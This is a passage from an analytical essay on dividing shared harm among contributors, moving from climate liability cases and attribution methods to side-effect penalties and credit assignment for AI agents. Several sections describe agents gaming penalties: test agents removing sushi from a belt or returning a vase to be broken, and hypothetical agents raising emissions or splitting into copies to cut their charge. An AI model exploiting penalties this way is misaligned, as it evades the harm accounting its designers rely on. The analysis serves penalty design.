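The result depends on the start date, because emissions since 1990 cover only a short stretch of the curve, and emissions since 1850 would cover a longer one. The test also concerns global damage, and near-linearity at that scale can hide large errors for a single country.

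Burke and colleagues assume that growth depends on temperature and its square, so growth peaks at some temperature. Suppose the peak is at 13°C, and a country's annual damage is the square of the difference between its temperature and 13°C. Suppose also that a hundred equal emitters together warm the country by 1°C.

| Country's temperature before and after warming | Actual damage | Sum of the 100 leave-one-out shares |
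|---|---|---|
| 25°C to 26°C | 25 | 26 |
| 13.5°C to 14.5°C | 2 | 3 |
| 12.5°C to 13.5°C | 0 | 1 |

The error is 4% in the hot country, in line with the small errors in the tests, but 50% in the second country. The third country has moved from slightly too cold to slightly too warm, so it is no worse off, yet every emitter's leave-one-out share is positive. The Aumann–Shapley shares sum to 25, 2 and 0 in the three countries. Most of the damage worldwide may well fall on countries like the first, but a lawsuit could come from any of the three.

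### When the harm is counted in deaths

Quilcaille, Callahan and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Source Attribution Methods for Linking Individual Actors to Climate Change*, compare the methods at each step from emissions to impacts. They find that the choice of simple climate model matters mainly in specific settings, while the choice of broader approach has stronger effects, especially on the treatment of uncertainty. Pattern scaling is fast but gives only a central estimate of local warming. More elaborate statistical models can reproduce local variability, but not the exact heatwave that occurred. Methods built around observed heatwaves are of limited use for studying future ones.

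They use heat deaths to show how these choices affect the result, and conclude that the strongly nonlinear relationship between temperature and mortality challenges the standard "but for" comparison. Callahan is a co-author, so this qualification comes from the group that developed the method.

Comparing damage with and without each emitter can produce shares that don't add up to the total. In a hypothetical city, heat kills nobody below 30°C, and deaths above that rise with the square of the excess. Ten equal emitters have together warmed the city by 1.5°C, which turns a day of 29.5°C into one of 31°C, and 100 people die. Without any one of the emitters, the temperature would have been 30.85°C and about 72 people would have died. Each emitter's leave-one-out share is about 28 deaths, and the ten shares sum to about 278, although only 100 people died. The stand-alone shares are all zero,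 because a single emitter would have raised that day's temperature only to 29.65°C. The Shapley value and the Aumann–Shapley rule both assign 10 deaths to each emitter.

A lawyer for the victims could truthfully argue that 28 people would have lived without this company's emissions, and the company's lawyer could just as truthfully argue that its emissions alone would have killed no one. Neither comparison can be used for all ten emitters at once.

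The problem is smaller when a company only wants to know what a future cut would achieve. *Even Small Companies Can Save Lives by Reducing Emissions* (2025) projects the temperature-related deaths that companies would avoid by meeting their emissions targets. It finds that the vast majority could each save at least one life, and that together they could save over 4.4 million. For one small company, deaths per extra tonne is the right measure. The results for all the companies can be safely added up only if that figure stays nearly constant when they all cut together.

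### What courts and legislatures have used

When payments are based on the account, the victims' behaviour also matters. Burke and colleagues define damage net of adaptation, so a country that spends money protecting itself against heat would receive less compensation. The first referee pointed out that this could discourage adaptation, and the authors agreed that designing payments that avoid this remains a practical challenge. The effect of adaptation on the amounts could be large. In one of their drafts, a scenario in which economies gradually became immune to further warming by 2100 cut the social cost of carbon by a third or by two thirds, depending on how far into the future they counted damage.

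Actual claims for money have used much simpler arithmetic. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, who lives in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, sued the German energy company RWE over the risk of a flood from a lake swollen by melting glaciers. Stuart-Smith, Otto and Wetzer explain in *Liability for Climate Change Impacts* that he put RWE's share of all human greenhouse gas emissions at 0.47% and asked the company to pay that share of the cost of protecting his property. A court in Essen dismissed the case because so many others had contributed to climate change. The appeal court in Hamm allowed the case to proceed to evidence but rejected it in May 2025 because it judged the flood risk to Lliuya's house too small. But it accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable under German civil law, even though many others had also contributed.

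Vermont and New York passed laws in 2024 to recover the costs of climate change from fossil-fuel companies. New York's law set a total of $75 billion over 25 years, divided according to emissions from 2000 to 2024 (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund Ruling Limits New York Law*). Two federal judges struck it down, on 31 August and 23 September 2026. The second judge ruled that it conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act and with federal power over foreign affairs, but did not reject the evidence that emissions impose costs (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*). The Justice Department had also asked a federal court to strike down Vermont's law, according to a press release reposted by CFW (2026, *New York Judge Blocks State of New York's Unconstitutional Climate Superfund Act*). That request was apparently still undecided at the end of August. At the time of the first New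 York ruling, the Supreme Court was preparing to hear a related climate case (Dalban, 2026, *Federal Judge Strikes Down New York's Climate Change Superfund Law*).

Both approaches are proportional, but they divide by different totals. Lliuya's claim divided RWE's emissions by everyone's, so RWE's share would not have changed if he had sued other companies too. New York divided a fixed sum among the companies covered by the law. A company with 1% of the world's emissions and 3% of the covered companies' emissions would owe 1% of the cost under Lliuya's approach and 3% under New York's. New York's method recovers the whole sum, but it charges the covered companies for the part that other emitters caused, unless the legislature has already subtracted that part.

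A proportional share is easy for a judge or a company to check because it takes only an emissions record and one division. Splitting a company in two doesn't change the combined share. Claimants also don't have to show that the damage would not have occurred without a particular emitter, which is the "but for" test that defeats many claims. Callahan and Mankin caution that some jurisdictions have limited similar theories that hold companies liable according to their market share.

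For worldwide losses from heat, the error from using proportional shares is probably small beside the fourfold uncertainty in the damage. But the method does not account for when a company emitted, and a simple fraction of cumulative CO2 leaves out how quickly methane's effect fades. Proportional shares are least reliable for a local harm with its own physical limits. The lake above Huaraz, for example, has grown 34-fold in volume, and the danger depends on how much water its natural dam can hold, so a company responsible for 0.47% of the world's emissions may have caused a different share of the danger.

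## Drawing up the account for an AI agent

A designer who wants to charge an AI agent for its part in a shared harm needs the same things as a climate researcher: a list of actors, a measured contribution from each, a response function and a baseline. Suppose an AI agent that controls irrigation pumps draws 2 units of water from a shared lake, a farm draws 3 and a factory draws 5. The damage to the lake is the square of the total drawn, or 100.

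| | Water drawn | Stand-alone share | Leave-one-out share | Shapley value | Aumann–Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 2 | 4 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| Farm | 3 | 9 | 51 | 30 | 30 |
| Factory | 5 | 25 | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Sum | 10 | 38 | 162 | 100 | 100 |

Alone, the agent would have caused 4 units of damage, which is its stand-alone share. Without it, the others would have drawn 8 units and caused 64 units of damage, so its leave-one-out share is 36. The stand-alone shares of all parties add up to 62 units less than the total damage, and their leave-one-out shares add up to 62 units more.

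The 62 units come from interactions, as multiplying out the square shows:

$$(2+3+5)^2 = 4 + 9 + 25 + 12 + 20 + 30$$

The last three terms exist only because two actors drew water from the same lake. Stand-alone shares omit them, leave-one-out shares count each one in full for both actors, and the Shapley value splits each one equally. The agent's Shapley share is therefore 4 + 6 + 10 = 20. The Aumann–Shapley rule assigns the same amount, 10, to every unit of water, which gives the same result.

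### What the designer can measure and what has to be assumed

| Climate account | Agent's account | Is it available? |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | A quantity of activity, such as litres pumped or requests sent | Usually, from meters and logs |
| Climate model | A simulator of the agent's environment | In narrow settings; otherwise assumed |
| Zero emissions | A default action, such as leaving the pump off | Always a choice |
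| Other emitters | People, firms and other agents | Often known only in part |

The agent's own activity is the easiest part to measure, but the quantity measured has to track the harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The agent could reduce its penalty by choosing a reaction that produces less waste, even if most of that waste is toxic.

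The farm and the factory may refuse to share their meter readings. The designer can still apply the Aumann–Shapley rule here, because the damage depends only on the total. The rule requires only the agent's 2 units and the total of 10, which might be estimated from the water level. On most other curves, the Shapley value also depends on how the remaining 8 units are divided among the other actors.

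Simulators exist for some tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward* (2026) trains an agent to prescribe antibiotics without breeding resistant bacteria. Its penalty for resistance is

$$R_{\mathrm{resist}} = 0.4\,(\rho_i + 20\,\rho_p^2)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the resistant fraction of one patient's bacteria and $\rho_p$ is the average for the ward. The shared harm enters as a square, as in the lake, but the formula doesn't divide it. If half of the ward's resistance had come from another hospital's prescribing, the agent would still pay for all of it. No comparable simulator exists for an agent that sends emails or trades shares. Its designer would have to assume a good deal about how people respond.

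Turning off a pump is an obvious default action, but doing nothing can be dangerous. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so a penalty based on that default would not count coffee the agent spilled in the car. Following the road would be a better default, but they found it hard to define a default like this that works for every task. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, instead compares each agent with one that acts at random. Seven of its ten test agents got negative scores, meaning a random replacement would have done better.

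The Shapley value and the Aumann–Shapley rule need a default for the farm and the factory too, whereas an ordinary side-effect penalty needs one only for the agent. The designer could avoid this by treating the other actors as background, but that changes the agent's share:

| Actors in the account | Background | Damage to divide | Agent's Aumann–Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, farm and factory | None | 100 | 20 |
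| Agent and farm | Factory | 75 | 30 |
| Agent | Farm and factory | 36 | 36 |

In the last row, the Aumann–Shapley share equals the leave-one-out share, as it did for American ozone when researchers treated all foreign pollution as background. A factory owner would want to be classed as background, because background actors are assigned no share.

### Actions that cannot be halved

The irrigation agent could draw 1 unit instead of 2, but an agent deleting a database or signing a contract either takes the action or doesn't. The Aumann–Shapley formula then has no intermediate levels for a simulator to evaluate and average over. The Shapley value can replace it because it needs only two settings for each actor, acting and not acting.

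Suppose the agent, the farm and the factory vote on opening a sluice gate, which takes two votes. All three vote yes, and the lake drains, causing damage of 100. Every stand-alone share is zero, because one vote doesn't open the gate. Every leave-one-out share is also zero, because the other two votes would have opened it anyway. The Shapley value is calculated as if the actors voted in random order, with the second vote opening the gate. Each actor is equally likely to cast that vote, so each gets a share of 33.3.

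The two rules are closely related even here. Let each actor vote yes with probability $t$, and let $t$ rise from 0 to 1. One actor's vote matters if exactly one of the other two has voted yes, which has probability $2t(1-t)$. Its average share is

$$100\int_0^1 2t(1-t)\,dt = 33.3$$

This is the Aumann–Shapley formula with probabilities in place of quantities. The mathematician Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that the calculation gives the Shapley value for any set of all-or-nothing actors.

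A divisible action can also cause an indivisible harm. Suppose all the fish in the lake die, a damage of 100, once the actors draw more than 7 units of water in total. The farm and the factory exceed this limit together, but neither exceeds it with only the agent. Adding the agent's water therefore never pushes the total over the limit, so the agent's Shapley value is 0, while the farm and the factory get 50 each. If the jump in damage is smoothed slightly so that the slopes exist, the agent's Aumann–Shapley share is still 20, and the other two shares are still 30 and 50.

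The agent's designer would prefer zero. But if the factory were two companies drawing 2.5 units each, the agent's Shapley value would rise to 16.7 without any change in pumping. This dependence on how the factory is divided into companies is a good reason to use the Aumann–Shapley rule when quantities are divisible.

### Difference rewards are leave-one-out shares

Since the 1990s, AI researchers have looked for ways to turn a team's result into a separate reward for each agent. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed one of the best-known methods. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* defines the reward of agent $\eta$ as

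$$r_\eta = R(\zeta) - R(\mathrm{CL}_\eta(\zeta))$$

where $R$ is the reward for the whole team, $\zeta$ describes what all the agents did, and $\mathrm{CL}_\eta$ replaces agent $\eta$'s part with a fixed value. If that value is zero, the reward is a leave-one-out share. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) compares it to the change in the total if the agent "had never existed", which is why Wolpert and Tumer called it the wonderful life utility. Researchers now usually call such rewards difference rewards.

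Wolpert and Tumer wanted agents to learn well and didn't need the rewards to add up. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so an action that raises the agent's reward also raises the team's. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states this for any reward of that form. Subtracting the term also removes much of the noise from other agents' actions.

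*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* tested this on a problem in which agents choose which night of the week to visit a bar, and the total reward depends on attendance. Agents that all received the team's reward took 1,250 weeks to find the best solution in one version of the problem and 6,500 in another. Agents with difference rewards were 5 times as fast in the first version and more than 30 times as fast in the second. These results support using difference rewards to train agents, but they don't show that 36 is the agent's fair share of the damage to the lake.

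### How side-effect penalties treat other people's changes

Most side-effect penalties were designed for a single agent. The 2020 survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* listed settings with several agents as an open question, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses a penalty with one agent and one baseline action. Such work treats other people and machines only as part of the environment, but the penalty still has to distinguish changes they cause from changes the agent causes.

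Krakovna and colleagues' penalty, relative reachability, measures how much harder it has become to reach other states of the world:

$$d(s_t; s_t') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\bigl(R(s_t'; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\bigr)$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state, $s_t'$ is the baseline state, and $R(x; s)$ is high if the agent can get from $x$ to $s$ quickly. If the agent breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state where the vase is intact, so it receives a large penalty.

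Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which looks at goals instead of states. Its basic penalty is

$$\sum_i \bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could achieve goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The goals can be random. In small test worlds, five were enough to prevent side effects that nobody had specified.

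How these penalties count changes made by other actors depends mainly on the baseline. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent is penalized for everyone's changes, which in the lake example would mean all 100 units of damage. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Agents with either penalty took the sushi off the belt to prevent the person from eating it, and scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

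If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent is no longer penalized for the sushi that the person eats. With either penalty, the agent then scored close to the ideal in the restaurant. But this baseline caused a problem in another test, where the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. With most versions of the penalties, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to be broken, as it would have been without the agent.

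Turner and colleagues introduced a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It is meant to account for how other agents, such as humans, respond, and it removed the incentive to put the vase back.

The stepwise baseline doesn't solve the problem of shared harm, however. Suppose the irrigation agent draws 1 unit on each of two days. Skipping the second day's pumping would reduce the total from 10 to 9 and the damage by 19. For the first day, the comparison assumes that the agent does nothing afterwards, so the total falls from 9 to 8 and the damage by 17. The two charges add up to 36, the same leave-one-out share as before. (This assumes that the penalty measures damage directly and follows each action's effects to the end.)

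Designers have begun to use explicit side-effect penalties on language-model agents too. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do each other favours that can harm an absent team. A penalty reduced the harm rate among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. Such harm involves one agent that asks for the favour and another that agrees. If the harm would not occur without both, leave-one-out would attribute all of it to each agent, while the Shapley value would attribute half to each.

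### Dividing a side effect among robots

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, come closest to the account described here. They study robots that do little or no harm alone but cause a problem together, for example by blocking a narrow warehouse corridor with large shelves. A central program calculates a joint penalty and divides it in two steps:

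$$b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(R^* + \epsilon + R - R_i^{\min}\Bigr), \qquad B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R$$

Here $B_i$ is robot $i$'s share, $R$ is the joint penalty, $R^*$ is the largest possible penalty, $R_i^{\min}$ is the lowest penalty robot $i$ could have achieved by changing only its own part, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The formula takes something like a leave-one-out share, adds a constant and scales the results so that they sum to the joint penalty.

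If 100 is the largest possible damage to the lake, the formula gives the agent 29.4, the farm 32.7 and the factory 37.9. The added constant brings the shares closer together, so the factory's share is only 1.3 times the agent's, although it drew 2.5 times as much water. A neighbour who drew no water would still get a share of 17.8. Rustagi and Saisubramanian intend robots that are already doing their best to get smaller shares than the others, but the formula never reduces those shares to zero.

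They rejected the Shapley value partly because it would take too much computation for hundreds of robots. In their experiments, though, the penalty depends on the logarithm of the number of robots that share a feature, such as carrying a large shelf through a corridor. If the default is to remove a robot entirely, robots with the same feature split that part of the penalty equally by symmetry, so their Shapley shares can be calculated without any simulation. Leave-one-out works badly on this curve, as it does for greenhouse gases. For ten identical robots and a penalty of $\log(N+1)$, the leave-one-out shares cover only 40% of the total.

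In a test, two small real robots spent 10.33% of their time in harmful states with Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method, compared with 38.86% with difference rewards and 40.33% with no attempt to avoid side effects. The division rule may not account for all of the improvement, because the version tested also learned to extend its penalties to unfamiliar situations, and the difference rewards did not.

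### When the others react

The shares for the lake assume that the farm and the factory would have drawn the same amounts whatever the agent did. In practice, people react to agents and agents react to one another. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) describes their effects as "interleaved rather than isolated". Suppose the factory drew 5 units to fill its tanks because the water was falling, but would have drawn only 4 without the agent. Removing the agent now lowers the total to 7 and the damage to 49, so the agent's pumping accounts for 51 units of damage instead of 36.

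*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) provides a method for dividing such an effect. Applied to the lake, the method first keeps the agent's 2 units and changes only the factory's reaction. The total falls from 10 to 9, so the reaction accounts for 19 units of damage, and the remaining 32 are the direct effect of the agent's water. Calculating the direct effect separately, with the factory still drawing 5, would give 36, and the two parts would sum to 55 instead of 51. If several agents react, the method uses the Shapley value to divide the part due to reactions among them.

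The method was tested on a simulator of sepsis treatment, in which an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override it. The test used 600 failed treatments and 8,728 alternative actions that would very probably have saved the patient. It measured how much of each action's effect passed through the clinician's later decisions and how much through the AI's. When these two effects were calculated separately, their sum differed from the joint effect by up to 95%, whereas the Shapley shares always added up to the joint effect.

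In one case, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given the treatment an 82% chance of success. About 54% of this effect came directly through the patient's condition and 46% through later decisions by the clinician and the AI. The AI's reactions accounted for 26.5% of the total effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician might bear only the remaining 73.5% of the blame for not overriding, because a clinician can't be expected to predict how an unfamiliar AI would have reacted.

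In a second experiment, a language model gave instructions to two agents that collect and deliver objects. When the researchers forced one agent to pick up a different object, the model changed its instructions, but its share of the effect was zero because it could influence the world only through the two agents. That may be the wrong result for a company that wants to hold the model responsible.

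The method is narrower than the lake account because it divides the effect of one action, not the whole harm. It also depends on assumptions that data can't confirm, since two models can fit everything observed in the ward and still give different answers about what would have happened to a particular patient. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between such models by making assumptions about how chance works, but they acknowledge that these assumptions often don't hold in practice.

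### Shapley values in teams of language models

Researchers have used the Shapley value to train teams of agents since at least 2020. According to *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), learning can become unstable when an algorithm has to estimate the value of many possible teams. The paper's method learns shares that satisfy the Shapley axioms without calculating them from the usual formula.

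Methods described as Shapley-based don't always compute the Shapley value. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains language-model agents with a credit it calls Shapley-based but computes as a leave-one-out difference. This training improved performance by an average of 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over other multi-agent methods. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) has self-interested agents bargain over payments, with the Shapley value as a guide, because they often can't observe what each of them contributed.

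In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of rule matters by running teams of four to six agents on planning, office, research and programming tasks and comparing leave-one-out shares with Shapley values and two variants. On average, leave-one-out ranked the agents much as the Shapley value did, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, and used between a half and a twelfth as much computation. In an office task where two agents had the same role, the correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. Either agent could do the work without the other, so leave-one-out gave them almost no credit.

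A good ranking is enough to find the agent that most needs improvement, but the charges in a bill must also add up to the total damage. Leave-one-out ranks the lake's three users correctly, yet the charges under it total 162 for damage of 100.

The choice of default also affected how credit was divided. When Lu and colleagues removed agents entirely, much of the credit went to the coordinating agent, because the team could barely function without it. When they instead replaced an agent's language model with another, the credit was spread more evenly. To save computation, they also tried asking a language model to predict how the team would do without a given agent. On one planning task, 30% to 52% of the predictions were wrong, mostly because the model predicted success where the real team failed, so a designer can't safely use such predictions as the response function.

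Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also avoid reruns. They use a language model to read the record of a single run and trace each part of the final answer to the agents that supplied it, then calculate Shapley values from these links. In a medical question-answering task with three agents, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every possible team, and the two methods' rankings correlated at 0.814. The approach resembles tagging in air-quality models and has the same weakness, because the record shows which agent supplied a fact but not whether another would have supplied it if that agent had not.

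These studies mostly divide credit for success, but Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, divide harm. They simulated economies, financial markets and social networks populated by language-model agents, and looked for the causes of events such as market crashes. They treat each action by each agent as a separate player. To remove an action, they replace it with one that experts consider safe and run the simulation again. The shares add up to the difference between the actual risk and the risk if every agent had acted safely.

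A simulated market with 10 agents and about 27 time steps has about 270 actions, far too many to calculate each action's share of the risk exactly, so Tang and colleagues estimated the shares by random sampling. In one version of the market, replacing the ten actions with the largest shares reduced the risk by 60%, compared with about 1% for ten random actions. But in one version of the simulated economy, replacing the top three actions raised the risk by 32%. As with air pollution, an action's share of a harm doesn't reliably predict how the harm will change without that action.

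Tang and colleagues calculate an agent's share by adding up the shares of its actions. This is close to Sprumont's version of the Aumann–Shapley rule for goods that come in whole units. Splitting an agent's actions between two agents wouldn't reduce their combined share, provided the actions stayed the same. An agent might still change its share by placing one large order instead of two small ones, because the method counts actions and ignores their size.

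### The missing Aumann–Shapley penalty

No published side-effect penalty appears to use the Aumann–Shapley rule itself. The closest method in AI trains teams of agents to play the computer game StarCraft II. *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2020) uses integrated gradients, the machine-learning form of the rule, to divide a team's expected future reward among its members. The shares sum to the team's total, and the method matched or beat the best existing methods.

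Yang and colleagues follow the actual sequence of events to the end of the game rather than a straight path from zero, because the straight path does not reflect how the game changes. The shares then depend on who acted first, as in Enting's differential method, so an irrigation agent that pumped before the factory would get a smaller share of the lake's damage than one that pumped after it.

An Aumann–Shapley penalty would instead scale every actor's activity together. This is straightforward for a lake, a power grid or a shared server if a simulator exists, because amounts of water, electricity and requests can all be scaled. The steps would be the same as for the climate model Hector. Nobody has tried such a penalty, perhaps because much of the existing research uses grid worlds and conversations, where the actions are moves and messages that can't be scaled down.

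## Testing the incentives the account creates

An Aumann–Shapley penalty would divide the lake's damage among everyone who drew water. An agent trained on that penalty would learn to reduce its own penalty, which doesn't always reduce the damage. This mismatch can arise in at least five ways, and a rule that handles one may fail badly on another.

### Average and marginal charges

Suppose the irrigation agent gains 30 by drawing its 2 units of water. The Aumann–Shapley rule charges it 20, so it pumps and comes out 10 ahead. But its pumping adds 36 to the damage, which is more than the 30 it gains. Its neighbours pay for the remaining 16 of that damage, because the pumping raises the price per unit from 8 to 10. This increases the farm's bill from 24 to 30 and the factory's from 40 to 50.

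Road traffic has the same problem. Harks and Miller (2011) describe average-cost sharing as the prevailing method in transport networks, where the cost of a road is the total delay, in *The Worst-Case Efficiency of Cost Sharing Methods*. Each driver experiences the average delay but doesn't bear the extra delay their car causes everyone else.

The economist Arthur Pigou proposed the standard remedy for pollution in 1920, a tax on each unit equal to the damage one more unit would do. At 10 units of water, the tax would be 20 per unit.

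| Rule | Agent's charge for 2 units | Does it pump for a gain of 30? | Sum of all charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Shapley | 20 | Yes | 100 |
| Leave-one-out, scaled to the total | 22.2 | Yes | 100 |
| Leave-one-out | 36 | No | 162 |
| Tax at marginal damage | 40 | No | 200 |

The tax is slightly too high for this agent because the agent is large enough that its water raises the slope from 16 to 20. For a single car under a national carbon tax, the difference would be negligible.

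The second row shows the effect of scaling the shares. UNFCCC's 2001 review noted that marginal estimates may not sum to the total and that scaling can correct this. Scaling is reasonable for describing past warming, but in the lake example it cuts the agent's charge from 36 to 22.2, so the agent pumps again.

Charges that exceed the damage are less of a problem than they seem. Samet and Tauman allow prices to bring in more or less than the cost, and leave open who gets the surplus or covers the loss. The government gets the surplus from a pollution tax. With a training penalty, no money changes hands, so nobody is overcharged when the penalties for three agents sum to 162. A designer could therefore train each agent on its leave-one-out share and use the Aumann–Shapley shares in reports, where the figures have to add up to the actual damage.

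This works only if nobody pays real money based on the report. If the agent's operator must pay a bill of 20, an agent trained to turn down the water loses the operator a profit of 10, so the operator has a reason to retrain it using the billed amount. In that case, the authority would do better to charge 36 and return the surplus to the lake's users in fixed amounts that don't depend on how much anyone pumps.

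The problem is smaller for bills that cover only the past. New York's climate law divided its bill according to past emissions, and an average charge can't distort decisions already made. But companies that expect another such law will treat the charge as a price on what they emit now.

### Doing more to be charged less

The Aumann–Shapley rule lacks demand monotonicity, so an agent can sometimes lower its charge by emitting more. This can happen with the particles that form from farm ammonia and traffic NOx. Suppose an AI agent managing a farm's fertiliser releases enough ammonia for 49 units of particles, while traffic emits enough NOx for 50. Ammonia is the scarce ingredient, so the rule charges the farm for all 49 units. If the agent instead releases enough ammonia for 51 units, NOx becomes the scarce ingredient. The rule then charges traffic for all 50 units and the farm for none, even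 though the farm's extra ammonia added a unit of particles to the air.

The agent could find the loophole by trial and error during training, without understanding the formula, because the charge falls as soon as the agent spreads more fertiliser. Real chemistry is smoother than this, so the charge would fall gradually instead of all at once, making the loophole easier to find by small steps.

A charge can correctly fall as emissions rise, as it does where extra NOx suppresses ozone. But a charge that falls while total harm rises is a warning sign. A designer with a simulator can check for this by increasing the agent's activity step by step and recalculating the charge and the total harm each time.

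Taxing the farm's ammonia at its marginal effect doesn't help, because that effect is 1 per unit when ammonia is scarce and 0 when it isn't, so the tax would also fall from 49 to 0. The leave-one-out share rises from 49 to 50 and the Shapley value from 24.5 to 25. Neither can fall when an agent emits more, as long as more pollution never reduces the total effect. This is a second reason to train on leave-one-out shares. Under the same condition, the Aumann–Shapley share can't fall either if there is a single gas whose effect depends only on the total emitted.

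### Dividing into copies

An AI agent can run as one instance or a thousand at little cost, whereas a company needs lawyers to set up a subsidiary. Suppose the irrigation agent divides its 2 units of water equally among several copies, each with its own entry in the account. The table gives the copies' combined charge.

| Rule | One agent | Two copies | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
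| Serial | 12 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Shapley value | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Aumann–Shapley | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Leave-one-out | 36 | 38 | 39.6 |

Stand-alone shares are the easiest to exploit, because each copy's share is the tiny damage it would do in an otherwise untouched lake. The serial rule of Moulin and Shenker is also vulnerable because it protects small users from the demands of large ones, so the agent gains by splitting into many small users. As the number of copies grows, the agent's total charge falls towards 4, a third of what it pays as one agent, and the farm and the factory pay the difference.

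Splitting an actor leaves its total Shapley value unchanged here only because damage is the square of the total. On other curves, splitting can raise or lower it, as it did for the two emitters. The combined leave-one-out share rises with the number of copies in the lake example but falls on a flattening curve. If the effect equals the square root of the total, emitter B's 16 units have a combined leave-one-out share of 2 when B is one actor and about 1.6 when B is split into sixteen.

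A designer who trains on leave-one-out shares should therefore remove all the copies together and give the group one charge. That requires knowing which instances belong together, which is hard if they run under different accounts. The Aumann–Shapley rule doesn't need this information, because each litre has the same price whichever copy pumped it.

Even that protection fails if the account leaves out small amounts. An exemption for charges below 1 would let the agent avoid its whole charge of 20 by running 21 copies. Courts face a similar question when they decide which contributions are too small to count. Plan B, a group that campaigns for climate litigation, describes a British case about a worker who developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs. Her employer had exposed her to asbestos that raised her risk by 18%, from 24 to 28.39 cases per million.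 Lord Phillips rejected the argument that only a doubling of the risk would be material, and doubted that anyone could define a negligible amount in numbers. A flexible standard like this is harder to calculate than a fixed cut-off, but it also makes it harder for an agent to avoid charges by splitting into copies.

### Harm at a threshold

Leave-one-out does well on the first two tests, but it can fail when harm occurs all at once at a threshold. Suppose ten polluters each add 2 units to a lake, and a harm of 100 occurs once total pollution reaches 10 units. The total is 20, so the harm would still occur if any one of them stopped. Each polluter's leave-one-out share and marginal effect are therefore 0, although its proportional share and Shapley value are both 10.

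If all ten polluters were trained on leave-one-out shares, each would pollute for a gain of 1, and together they would cause a harm of 100 for a benefit of 10. No polluter could prevent this alone, because six would have to stop. The "but for" test in law has the same problem. In an Australian case that Plan B quotes, Chief Justice Mason said that when either of two acts would have been enough to cause the harm, the test gives the result, "contrary to common sense, that neither is a cause".

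A charge of 10 each is better, because anyone who gains less than that from polluting will stop. As polluters leave, the charge on the rest rises, reaching 20 each when five are left. When only four are left, there is no harm and no charge. A thousand polluters charged 0.1 each would still bear the whole harm between them, so the small size of each share isn't the problem.

But suppose each polluter gains 15. Each pays 10 and carries on, so the group gains 150 and causes 100 in harm, for a net gain of 50. Four polluters could have gained 60 without causing any harm. The proportional charge gives no polluter a reason to stop, because stopping loses 15 and saves only 10. A small share of a catastrophe can therefore be fair to report but inadequate as a charge.

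Climate change may have thresholds of this kind. The Bonn experts noted in 2001 that a small additional change in temperature could greatly increase the damage from catastrophic changes, which would make it very hard to attribute that damage to individual sources.

One reply is to charge for risk before anyone knows where the threshold is. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40 units. Each polluter's 2 units then raise the chance of harm by 5 percentage points, so its expected leave-one-out share is 5. The ten shares sum to 50, which equals the expected harm, because expected harm now rises in a straight line with emissions instead of jumping at a known threshold. The charge applies whether or not the harm occurs. But it depends on the designer's beliefs about the threshold, and a designer who is confident that total emissions have already passed it would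 set the charge at zero.

British courts took a similar approach to asbestos. Mesothelioma was thought to come from a single exposure, so a worker with several negligent employers couldn't prove which of them had caused it. In 2002 the House of Lords allowed such workers to recover damages from an employer that had materially increased the risk. In 2006 it limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but later that year Parliament made each one liable for the full amount. Full liability protects a victim when some of the employers have gone bankrupt. Used as a training penalty, full liability would charge each of the ten polluters 100 and stop all of them, including the four who could have polluted safely.

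Limiting the quantity is simpler than pricing it when the harm is severe and begins at a threshold. The ten polluters could receive permits for 0.9 units each, which keeps the total at 9, and trade them if some need the water more. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that limits tend to work better than prices when damage rises steeply compared with the cost of cutting back. The equivalent for an AI agent is a cap on pumping that no reward can outweigh.

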